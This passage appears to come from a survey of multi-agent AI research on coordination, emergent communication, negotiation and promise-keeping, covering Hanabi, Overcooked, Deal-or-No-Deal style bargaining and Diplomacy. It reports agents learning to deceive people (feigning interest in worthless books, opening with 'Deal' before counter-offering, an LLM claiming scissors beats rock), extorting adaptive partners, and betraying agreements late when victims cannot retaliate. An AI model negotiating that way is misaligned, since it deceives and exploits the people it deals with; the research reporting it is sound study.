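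Jha and colleagues first tried a simpler game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different green squares. In a fixed grid, self-play agents learn something like "red goes up and blue goes down", and fail with partners that learned the reverse. An agent trained with a varied population can learn to go wherever its partner isn't going, but fails if the squares move. Jha and colleagues therefore moved the squares and the starting points in every training game. On the original grid, which they had kept out of training, their agents scored 0.931 with partners from other training runs, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner.

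Rearranging the kitchen makes many bad habits useless. "Always use the top pot" works in one kitchen but is meaningless in the next, while "use the pot the other cook isn't using" works in most of them. In the Overcooked study with people, teams with the new agent scored higher than teams with agents from population training, and participants rated the new agent's cooperation above that of agents trained by any other method.

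This is probably the clearest evidence so far that plain self-play, in a varied enough world, can produce a partner people like. But the kitchens all used walls from the same five layouts, and every task was making soup. Jha and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt to train on varied kitchens that generalised poorly to new partners, though it did not exclude kitchens where the task was impossible. Variety can only remove conventions that stop working when the surroundings change. Driving on the left works on every street if everyone does it, so an agent that has practised on a billion streets could still learn to drive on the opposite side from its human partners.

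### Which partners do people prefer?

People may dislike a partner that helps them score well. In one Hanabi experiment, 29 people played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and said they understood it better. The three participants who reached 24 points with the Other-Play agent all strongly preferred SmartBot, even though two of them had scored about half as much in total with it. One participant complained that when given information, the Other-Play agent "just throws it away".

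*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* followed this up with 241 people and more agents. This time, Other-Play and SmartBot received similar ratings for teamwork. The results may differ because most people in the smaller experiment considered themselves experienced, and these participants had judged Other-Play much more harshly than the novices had. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so learned agents can be more popular than rule-based agents written by people who know the human conventions.

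The 2025 experiment also looked for measurements that predict these ratings. Excluding a bot that moved at random, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating was only 0.20. An agent's average score with a range of unrelated AI agents had almost no correlation with its rating, at 0.05. Obvious blunders mattered despite being rare. Discarding a card the agent should have known was playable on one more turn in every hundred was associated with a rating 9 points lower on a 35-point scale. The agents differed by only about half a percentage point on this measure, so the actual effect was closer to 4 or 5 points. Off-belief agents made this mistake least often.

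Training only for a high score can miss what people care about in a partner. A team can recover from one absurd discard and still score well, but the human partner may stop relying on the agent's judgement.

### When interests conflict

All these methods assume that the partner wants the same outcome. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used self-play in a game where that is only partly true. Two players, each assigned a colour, collect coins of both colours. A player gains one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two, so the pair loses a point overall.

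Agents rewarded only for their own points took coins of both colours throughout training, so their joint score stayed around zero. They failed because each did what earned it the most points at the time, not because their conventions were incompatible. When the researchers added a reward for keeping the two players' points balanced, the agents learned to leave each other's coins alone. This required no human data, but the designers had to build in the concern for the other player that self-play had failed to produce.

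McKee and colleagues then had 501 people play with four agents: one selfish, one considerate, and a clumsy version of each that made half its moves at random. In the last of three experiments, 301 people played one game with one of the agents and then chose whether to play the next with it or alone. Their rating of the agent's warmth predicted this choice better than their score did, and each extra point of warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would play with it again. Their rating of its competence made no clear difference. Some people felt guilty about taking advantage of the considerate agents, and one admitted to stealing coins "because it was easy". Others were furious with the selfish agents.

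People can thus exploit a partner they like, a problem that hardly arises in Overcooked or Hanabi. Training with a varied population may make this worse, because the best response to a half-trained partner is to help it in a cooking game, but may be to take advantage of it in a game with conflicting interests. The Diplomacy agent BRBot had a similar problem when it learned to exploit mistakes that clones make and people don't.

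The results from shared-score games are still partly relevant to Diplomacy. An agent that makes room for others, copes with their mistakes and doesn't depend on private codes should be easier to work with there too, at least once it has decided to cooperate. But the methods used to train such an agent give it no reason to keep a promise when it would gain by breaking it. "Off-Belief Learning" leaves games with conflicting interests to future work, and its method's guarantee is weaker in Diplomacy because players move simultaneously.

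Conversation is a harder obstacle because the rules of a game treat the words "yes" and "no" as interchangeable, like two colours in Hanabi. If Other-Play shuffled the words separately for each player, no word could have a fixed meaning, and agents would learn to ignore them. An off-belief agent that starts from random play would treat "I'll support you into Belgium" as noise. Practising with 32 self-taught partners would expose an agent to many private languages, but almost certainly not to English. These methods succeed in Hanabi partly because the rules require every hint to be true, whereas the rules of Diplomacy don't guarantee a promise, and its meaning comes entirely from human convention.

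## Can agents that talk only to each other learn to negotiate in words people understand?

Two copies of an agent can use any code, provided they both use the same one. Suppose a speaker $s$ turns what it sees into a message, and a listener $l$ turns the message into an action. Let $\sigma$ be a reshuffling of the vocabulary, such as one that swaps "hat" and "ball". If the speaker applies $\sigma$ before sending and the listener undoes it, the listener acts exactly as before, so the pair's score $J$ stays the same:

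$$J(\sigma\circ s,\; l\circ\sigma^{-1})=J(s,l).$$

Even ten words can be assigned to ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways. All of these assignments earn the same score in self-play, and at most one matches English.

### Codes that work but that nobody else can read

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) studied such codes in a guessing game. One agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, such as "dotted". Each attribute has four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The other agent has to name the values of two of the three attributes, and only it knows which two. It asks two questions, gets an answer to each, and then guesses. Every question and answer is a single symbol with no preset meaning. Both agents gain 1 point if the guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong.

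The agents learned to solve the game perfectly for the objects they trained on. The researchers kept 20% of the objects out of training to see whether the codes also worked for new ones.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Training objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4, and the answerer forgets the first question | 100% | 74.4% |

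When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions. It had learned a pair of symbols for each object, much like a catalogue number, and had no pair for an object it had never seen.

The second version has one question symbol per attribute and one answer symbol per value. The asking agent used its first symbol to indicate which pair of attributes it needed, and its second symbol had no consistent meaning. The answering agent spread the information over both replies, so the second made no sense without the first. The agents did not develop the exchanges one might expect from these symbols, such as "colour?" followed by "blue".

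The last version was the only one in which the agents used separate symbols for colour, shape and style and gave a consistent answer for each value. A person could learn this code, but would need a short table to do so. The test covered only about 13 new objects, so the percentages are rough, though the differences between the versions are large.

Agents also lack some of the pressures that shape human speech. People tend to use short expressions for common meanings. According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), artificial speakers instead tend to make messages as long as the channel allows, because longer messages are easier for the listener to tell apart.

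### Why a listener might stop listening

Kottur's agents shared a goal, but agents whose interests conflict may not develop a code at all. In a babbling equilibrium, the speaker's messages are unrelated to what it knows, and the listener ignores them. Neither can do better by changing alone, because the listener would learn nothing from the messages and the speaker would still be ignored. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, even if the players want exactly the same thing. Agents that learn from scratch begin close to this equilibrium because they start out sending random messages.

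If the players' interests are directly opposed, no equilibrium gives them a better or worse result than babbling. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. The speaker divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth is in. The closer their interests, the more informative the reports can be.

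For example, suppose an adviser knows the right budget for a job, which is equally likely to be anything from \$0 to \$100. The client sets the budget and wants to get it right, but the adviser wants it to be \$10 higher. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the budget the client sets and the one that person wants.

If the client believed exact figures, the adviser would add \$10 to every one. A client who expected this would subtract \$10, so the adviser would add \$20, and so on. But the adviser can credibly say "low" or "high". Let $c$ be the dividing line between them and $b$ the extra amount the adviser wants. The client responds to "low" with the middle of the lower range, $c/2$, and to "high" with the middle of the upper one, $(c+100)/2$. An adviser exactly at the line must be equally happy with both budgets, so the amount it wants has to lie halfway between them:

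$$c+b=\frac12\left(\frac c2+\frac{c+100}2\right),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c=50-2b.$$

With $b=10$, the line between "low" and "high" is at \$30, and the client sets a budget of \$15 after hearing "low" or \$65 after hearing "high". An adviser whose job needs exactly \$30 would like \$40, which is \$25 from either budget. The adviser prefers to say "low" when the job needs less than \$30 and "high" when it needs more, so it has no reason to lie.

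For other values of $b$, the same reasoning gives the largest number of different reports that can be credible. The last column shows the client's typical error (the root mean square).

| Extra amount the adviser wants | Most reports possible | Client's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| \$0 | No limit | \$0 |
| \$1 | 7 | \$6 |
| \$5 | 3 | \$13 |
| \$10 | 2 | \$18 |
| \$25 or more | 1 | \$29 |

A single report is the same as babbling. The other rows show the best that talk can achieve, but agents may still get stuck babbling in any of those cases.

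Negotiations usually involve several items, which can make honest talk easier. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so the buyer has no reason to believe general praise. But the seller can credibly say which good is better, because this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. In a bargaining game, "I'd rather have the hats than the balls" may be credible for a similar reason, if a true ranking helps both players find a good trade. It isn't always credible, because a player may gain by pretending to want something and then giving it up.

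### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested whether agents trained without human data would learn to talk in a game much like Deal or No Deal. Two agents divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. They take turns proposing a division. If one accepts the other's latest proposal, they split the items that way. If they run out of turns, both score zero. The number of turns varies between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit the agent making the last offer could demand almost everything.

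The researchers varied the agents' rewards and how they could communicate. Selfish agents earned only their own points, while prosocial agents earned the pair's total. The agents could have a channel that showed each proposal to the other side, a channel for strings of arbitrary symbols, both, or neither. Without the proposal channel, an agent had to decide whether to accept an offer it couldn't see, and the symbols were its only possible clue to what the offer contained.

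The table gives the pair's total as a share of the most they could have earned together, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Agents | No messages | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The symbols didn't help selfish agents, which mostly repeated a single one. Their combined score of 75% didn't come from negotiating. In each game one agent or the other took everything, and a pair's total can be fairly high even when one side gets nothing.

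Prosocial agents used the symbols well, though this is also somewhat hard to see from their total score, because they scored 95% without any messages. Cao and colleagues got better evidence by training a separate program to guess the agents' private values from their messages. For prosocial pairs, it guessed the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. For selfish pairs, it was right only 25% of the time. In the prosocial pairs, the second agent described what it wanted, and the first used that information to work out the best division.

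Selfish agents learned to bargain when they could see each other's proposals. Each ended up with more than half of the points available to it, and they lowered their demands as the talks went on. But the designers had fixed what a proposal meant, and any accepted proposal took effect automatically. In ordinary conversation, speakers have to establish what they mean and commit to the deal themselves.

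A code that works for one pair of agents may not work for another, even when the agents are prosocial. Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of five prosocial partners. The partners used symbols so differently that correlations between their symbol use ranged only from about −0.23 to 0.27.

Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, found that partial cooperation can be enough for language to emerge, whereas Cao and colleagues had taken their own results as evidence that language needs cooperation. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' game, a speaker sees a point on a circle and sends a message, and a listener then picks a point. The researchers set the angle between the points the two agents want picked, from 0°, where they want the same thing, to 180°, where they want opposite things. Selfish agents trained with standard methods passed on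 less information as the angle grew, and almost none from 120°, roughly as Crawford and Sobel's theory would suggest.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, in which a message changes what the listener does but only the speaker benefits. In the negotiation game, they could not reproduce the earlier result for selfish agents with cheap talk, and one agent learned to hide its proposal. After they changed the rule for how a negotiation ends, selfish agents did learn to communicate. The original failure therefore seems to have depended partly on the details of the game, so it does not show that selfish agents can't learn to communicate.

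It can be hard to tell whether agents are communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, describe agents whose messages accurately predicted the sender's next actions but had no effect on the other agents. To test whether a listener uses the messages, researchers have to change or block them and see whether the listener acts differently.

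None of these agents produced anything a person could negotiate with. Even the prosocial agents' code would have been gibberish to a human partner.

### Learning to haggle in English

Lewis and colleagues therefore started with human dialogues. They trained a neural network on most of the dialogues they had collected to predict the players' next words and the final division of the items. The network wrote fluent English but was a weak negotiator, too willing to compromise.

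They then improved it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more or less likely depending on the reward that follows. The learner talked to a copy of the original network that stayed fixed. After each dialogue, the program adjusted the probability of every word the learner had written, with a weight of

$$\gamma^{T-t}(r-\mu),$$

where $r$ is the learner's final score, $\mu$ is its running average, $t$ is the word's place in the dialogue and $T$ is the dialogue's length. Words from above-average negotiations became more likely and the rest less likely. With $\gamma=0.95$, words near the end counted most. After every four of these updates, the learner had one update on human dialogues.

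The researchers kept the partner fixed because they had found that when both agents learned, their messages diverged from human language, a problem called language drift. The score depends only on how the agents divide the items, so they lose no points if they both shift to the same new usage. A fixed partner trained only on English limits this drift because it will misunderstand odd messages, and the deal may then fail.

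Lewis and colleagues also tried planning during the conversation. Before each turn, the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the dialogue for each, and sent the message with the highest average score. They tested all the versions with the original imitation network and with people recruited online, who thought they were talking to other humans. Few seemed to realize they weren't.

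| Agent | Agent's score / imitation network's score | Deals | Agent's score / person's score | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 / 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 / 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 / 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 / 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score with the imitation network from 5.4 to 7.1 but lowered its score with people from 4.7 to 4.3. It scored slightly more when it reached a deal with a person (6.4 points instead of 6.2), but it reached fewer deals. The people also scored less, so the average total for both sides dropped from 10.5 to 9.3 points. The version that planned ahead but had no reinforcement learning had the best average score with people.

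The main reason seems to be that people walked away. The trained agents often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. The imitation network usually gave in, but people often preferred to score nothing rather than give in to such a stubborn opponent.

The agents also used some English phrases without their usual meaning. The version with both reinforcement learning and planning sometimes opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had picked up a pattern from the human dialogues, where such openings usually come at the end and are seldom followed by more bargaining. The agent may have used "Deal" to make its partner stop arguing.

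Perplexity, a standard measure of fluency, barely reflects this. It is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next word of a human message. It rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reinforcement learning.

### Pretending to want the books

The agents feigned interest in worthless items in many dialogues. In one, an agent and a person were dividing four books, two hats and a ball. The agent valued each hat at 5 points and everything else at zero. It first asked for the books and hats and offered the person the ball. When the person refused, the agent said that it needed the hats and the person could have everything else. The person accepted, which gave the agent the maximum 10 points and the person 6.

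No one had programmed this tactic, and the people in the training dialogues were generally honest. Lewis and colleagues describe the tactic as deception that the agents learned simply by pursuing their goals. That seems a fair description of the effect, though asking for the books is not quite the same as saying they are valuable. The person may not have lost anything in this case, because an honest request for just the hats would have led to the same division if they had accepted it. But they might well have held out for one hat, worth 2 points to them, if they hadn't just seen the agent apparently give up four books.

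Understandable language may even make deception easier, since a person can't be misled by a demand for books that they can't read.

### Did Facebook shut the agents down?

In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down the bargaining agents because they had invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including an Australian television report that called the incident an "artificial intelligence emergency".

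The agents developed a shorthand when they had no incentive to stick to English. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The researchers changed the training setup because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and they continued the work rather than ending the experiment out of fear. Kahn's article draws on an interview with Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers. The 2017 paper supports this account, giving divergence from human language as the reason for keeping one agent fixed.

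Kahn explains the shorthand as the most efficient way for the agents to negotiate. That may be true, but if nothing in training keeps agents close to human usage, they can also drift into a code that works only as well as English.

### Mixing self-play with human examples

The usual way to limit drift is to alternate self-play with training on human examples, as Lewis and colleagues did. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways to combine the two. In one game, a speaker describes an object in an artificial language and a listener has to reconstruct it. In the other, the speaker describes a photograph in English, with a 100-word vocabulary, and the listener has to pick it out from ten photographs.

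Lowe and colleagues found that it was better to use all the human examples before starting self-play. Some researchers had hoped to do the reverse, letting agents invent a language first and then teaching them to translate it.

A small version of the object game shows why. It has ten words for ten kinds of object, and the examples cover only some of the words. An agent that learns the examples first can use self-play to fill in the gaps, because the remaining words have to stand for the remaining objects. An agent that starts with self-play already has a meaning for every word by the time it sees the examples. The examples then correct only the words they cover, so two words can end up with the same meaning, which breaks the agent's original code without teaching it the intended one.

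Starting with invented languages was worse even when those languages were unusually good. The researchers trained an agent on 50 artificial languages they had built with exactly the same structure as the target language. To reach 95% accuracy, it still needed three times as many examples of the target language as an agent based on agents that had seen the examples first.

One round of human examples wasn't enough, though. In the photograph game, agents that learned from captions and then switched permanently to self-play did much worse than agents that kept alternating between the two. Accuracy with the English captions usually fell after each round of self-play, then rose to a higher level than before after the next round of examples. Over time, the agents moved towards a language that fitted the captions and worked in the game. Keeping the speaker fixed after its initial training helped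 slightly more, but the differences between the alternating methods were small.

Agents trained with this repair can still develop different habits. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 agents with 10,000 captions each, but the agents still often disagreed about photographs, and their results varied when they played with one another. Combining what the 50 had learned into a single agent improved results.

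These experiments leave out much of what makes negotiation hard. Each game consists of one message and one reply, a recorded caption or a program replaces a live human speaker, and both agents always want the same result. The experiments also predate agents that start as large language models, which are trained on far more human text.

The shared goal matters most here. Lowe and colleagues assume that an agent can earn a high reward while speaking the target language, so learning from the examples and learning from the reward eventually favor the same behavior. In bargaining the two can keep conflicting, because the way people usually talk doesn't earn the most points. Lewis and colleagues trained their agents on human dialogues again after every four updates, which kept the agents' sentences readable. The agents still said "Deal" when they hadn't agreed, and asked for books they didn't want.

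## When does self-interested training produce agents that keep promises?

An agent trained through self-play and rewarded only for its own score may still keep a promise if breaking it would lose the agent more later than it gains now. A Prisoner's Dilemma repeated many times by the same two players shows when this is the case.

### What a broken promise costs

Suppose Ann and Ben promise each other to cooperate in every round. Each round, they decide at the same time whether to cooperate or to break the promise and defect. The table gives Ann's points first.

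| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, Ann does better by defecting whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Over many rounds, she also has to consider how Ben will react. Let $\delta$ be the weight she puts on the next round compared with this one. This can represent her patience or the chance that there will be a next round.

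Suppose Ben cooperates until Ann first defects, and then defects for ever. If Ann keeps her promise, she scores 3 in every round, which is worth $3+3\delta+3\delta^2+\dots=3/(1-\delta)$. If she breaks it, she scores 5 now and at most 1 in each later round. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3\ge 5-4\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta\ge 0.5.$$

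At $\delta=0.5$, all later rounds together count as much as the current one, so losing 2 points in each later round cancels the 2 points Ann gains now. At $\delta=0.9$, the later rounds together count nine times as much as the current one, so she would give up 18 points to gain 2.

Milder retaliation deters defection only if players are more patient. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If Ann defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating, she gains 2 points now, loses 3 in the next round, and loses nothing after that. She is deterred only if $3\delta\ge2$, so $\delta$ must be at least two thirds.

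Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. If Ben always defects, Ann scores 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she has no reason to cooperate. Self-play can therefore produce either two agents that keep their promises or two that never do.

Retaliation also sustains cooperation only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, neither can be punished for defecting in that round, so both defect. Defecting in the round before then can't make the last round any worse, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019) sets out this argument, but adds that in practice people often cooperate anyway.

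### Why ordinary learners defect

Retaliation deters an agent from defecting only if its partner already retaliates when the agent first tries it, and at the start of training the partner usually doesn't. Suppose Ben cooperates with probability $p$ after Ann has cooperated and with probability $q$ after she has defected. In a long game, Ann averages $3p$ points a round if she always cooperates and $5q+(1-q)=1+4q$ if she always defects.

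Against tit-for-tat, where $p=1$ and $q=0$, Ann earns 3 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But an untrained Ben acts roughly at random, so $p$ and $q$ are both about 0.5. Ann then averages 1.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so she learns to defect. Ben learns the same from playing against her. Once both nearly always defect, neither gains by rewarding cooperation, because the other rarely cooperates.

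Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that agents starting from random settings did learn to defect with high probability, even with exact calculations of which changes would raise their rewards. They attribute this to each agent treating the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. Their alternative, LOLA, takes the partner's learning into account. Agent 1 chooses its settings $\theta^1$ to increase

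$$V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

$V^1$ and $V^2$ are the two agents' expected total rewards, and $\theta^2$ is the partner's current settings. $\Delta\theta^2$ is the partner's next step towards a higher reward for itself, and $\eta$ sets the size of that step. Since the step depends on agent 1's settings, $\theta^1$, agent 1 can influence what its partner learns. If agent 1 starts returning cooperation and punishing defection, cooperating becomes more rewarding for the partner, so the partner's next step makes it cooperate more. Methods that steer a partner's learning this way are called opponent shaping.

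In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents typically learned something close to tit-for-tat. LOLA also earned the highest average reward in a tournament of the same game against other learning algorithms. Selfish agents can therefore learn to reciprocate even when their reward doesn't include the other player's welfare.

But LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when the partner is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without being shaped in return. The assumption fits people even less well. LOLA assumes small, predictable changes in strategy, but a person who feels cheated may change their whole strategy after one round.

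### Learning from a mixture of partners

A more recent approach drops the explicit model of the partner's learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that can remember a whole game and adjust their play as it goes on. Each game had 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In half of the games, a learner met another learner. In the rest, it met a simple program whose probability of cooperating depended only on which of the four possible results the previous round had. These probabilities, and the one for the first round, were chosen at random. The learner wasn't told which kind of partner it had.

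These agents learned to cooperate with each other when they trained against both simple programs and other learners. They ended up defecting when they trained only against one another, and also when they received a label identifying their partner. Cooperation seems to have depended on having to identify the partner from its behaviour.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues split the process into three stages:

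1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to identify each one during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this adaptable agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, meaning that it steered the adaptable agent into cooperating on unfair terms and took more of the reward.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate, and both became more cooperative.

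The cooperation is thus a kind of truce between agents that could each exploit a more accommodating partner. The second stage suggests a risk for humans, because a person who adapts to the agent without pushing back is in much the same position as the frozen agent, though Weis and colleagues did not test their agents with people.

The experiment does show that training purely against copies can leave agents without a reason to pay attention to a partner's behaviour. The random programs contained no human data, but they came from outside the learning process, and their variety gave agents that reason. Paying attention to a partner's behaviour is also what makes retaliation effective.

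### Do language models learn to keep faith?

Language models can develop this problem too, even though they have read a great deal about fairness and cooperation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) tested models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, in three games. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with neutral names for the two actions so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. At first, all the models averaged more than they would have earned by always defecting. After ordinary reinforcement learning against themselves, their average fell to that level. Training made them greedy in the other two games too.

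The most revealing of these is Trust-and-Split, in which two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, both receive a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends the other one free-text message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If their demands add up to more than ten, each receives coins in proportion to their demand. The hands and demands become public before the next round, so a player can discover a lie and respond to it.

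If both players always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they tell each other their hands and the winner takes all ten, each player gets 100 points half the time, for an average of 50. But the loser of a round has to give up coins and trust the other player to do the same later.

After ordinary training, the agents told each other their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. Their honesty probably didn't lose them any coins, because a partner who asks for everything regardless has no use for the information. When the researchers instead used ordinary training against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, the trained model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with little time to reason,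 accepted this. So an agent that is honest with its copies can still learn to lie to a partner that believes it.

Piche and colleagues then tried a form of opponent shaping called Advantage Alignment. In ordinary training, an action becomes more likely in proportion to its advantage $A_t^1$, which is how much better it turned out than expected for agent 1. Advantage Alignment instead uses

$$A_t^1+\beta\gamma A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1.$$

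$A_t^2$ is the partner's advantage from the same round, $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term, and $\gamma$ gives less weight to rounds further away. The sum measures how well agent 1 has been doing lately. The extra term favours actions that help the partner if agent 1 has done well, and actions that hurt the partner if it has done badly and the sum is negative. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate, much like tit-for-tat.

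The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for versions of the model Qwen-2.5-7B. Ordinary training rewarded the greedy agents for their own points and the prosocial agents for the pair's total.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Prosocial | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
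| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Prosocial | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Prosocial agents did almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents exploited them badly. Advantage Alignment agents gained less from cooperation but were much harder to exploit. They also took somewhat more than their fair share from prosocial agents. When the researchers trained a new, selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because it could find no strategy with a higher reward.

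The method isn't dependable yet. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. When the researchers tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model's output became garbled. Training also needs access to the partner's rewards, which is easy to arrange between copies but not with a person. Piche and colleagues also tested practice against older copies without the extra term, and every run ended in greedy play. Older copies may be too similar to the current agent to teach it to reciprocate.

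### Agreements between Diplomacy agents

A cheated player can always retaliate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Diplomacy the victim may have lost the armies it needs to do so. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied how far retaliation can protect agreements in that game. They took no-press agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained first on human games and then through self-play, froze the agents' networks, and added procedures for making agreements.

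The agents did not write messages. They negotiated through two fixed protocols, each covering only the coming turn:

- Under Mutual Proposal, two players can agree on peace. Neither may then move into a province the other occupies or a supply centre it owns, or help anyone else to do so. The agreement takes effect if both propose it.
- Under Propose-Choose, an agreement lists the exact orders that both players will give to all their units. Each player offers one such plan to each of the others and then picks a single plan from those it has made or received. Two players have an agreement if they pick the same one.

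To judge an agreement, an agent simulates the next turn with and without it and estimates each side's chance of winning from the positions that follow. For Propose-Choose, it looks for plans with a high value of

$$(d_1-d_1^0)(d_2-d_2^0),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two players' chances of winning with the agreement, and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their chances without it. This is the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose France and England would each have a 14% chance without a deal. A plan that gives France 20% and England 15% scores $6\times1=6$, while a plan that gives both 17% scores $3\times3=9$. The agent prefers the second plan, even though the first adds more to their combined chances, because England is more likely to accept it. The agent also takes into account that either player might get a better deal from someone else.

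As long as agreements were binding, negotiators won more often than silent agents of the same playing strength. In games that mixed the two, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal. Each negotiator's advantage grew with the number of others it could make deals with.

### Breaking agreements and punishing it

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. A Simple Deviator makes agreements like the other agents, then chooses its orders as if it had made none. A Conditional Deviator works out its best orders on the assumption that its partner will keep the agreement, and breaks the agreement whenever it expects to gain. If its neighbour has agreed to peace, for example, it can leave their shared border unguarded or march across it. Deviators won up to about three times as often as agents that always kept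 their agreements.

The researchers tried two defences. Binary Negotiators make no further agreements with a player that has broken one with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and, for the rest of the game, choose their orders to maximise

$$V_i-\alpha V_j,$$

where $V_i$ is the agent's own estimated chance of winning, $V_j$ is that of the player who broke the agreement, and $\alpha$ was 1. A Sanctioning Agent will thus give up one percentage point of its own chances if this costs the offender more than one.

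Refusing further deals with deviators greatly reduced their advantage and sometimes eliminated it. Sanctions worked better, and when most agents were Sanctioning Agents, a Conditional Deviator won much less often than they did.

But a Conditional Deviator recklessly breaks an agreement for even a slight gain. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another. They tried many combinations of the two thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games with six Sanctioning Agents.

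| Best Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Average turn of the first broken agreement | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a broken agreement | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Breaking agreements still gave an agent an advantage, but only of 1.7%. If every game had a winner, that would mean winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. Almost all of the promises in these games were therefore true.

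However, the percentage of agreements kept is a poor guide to how far to trust the agent. It kept nearly all of its agreements, but it broke the rest when it had the most to gain and its victims could do the least about it, and it then won more than half of those games. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma predicts late betrayal too, because players have less future cooperation to lose near the end of a game.

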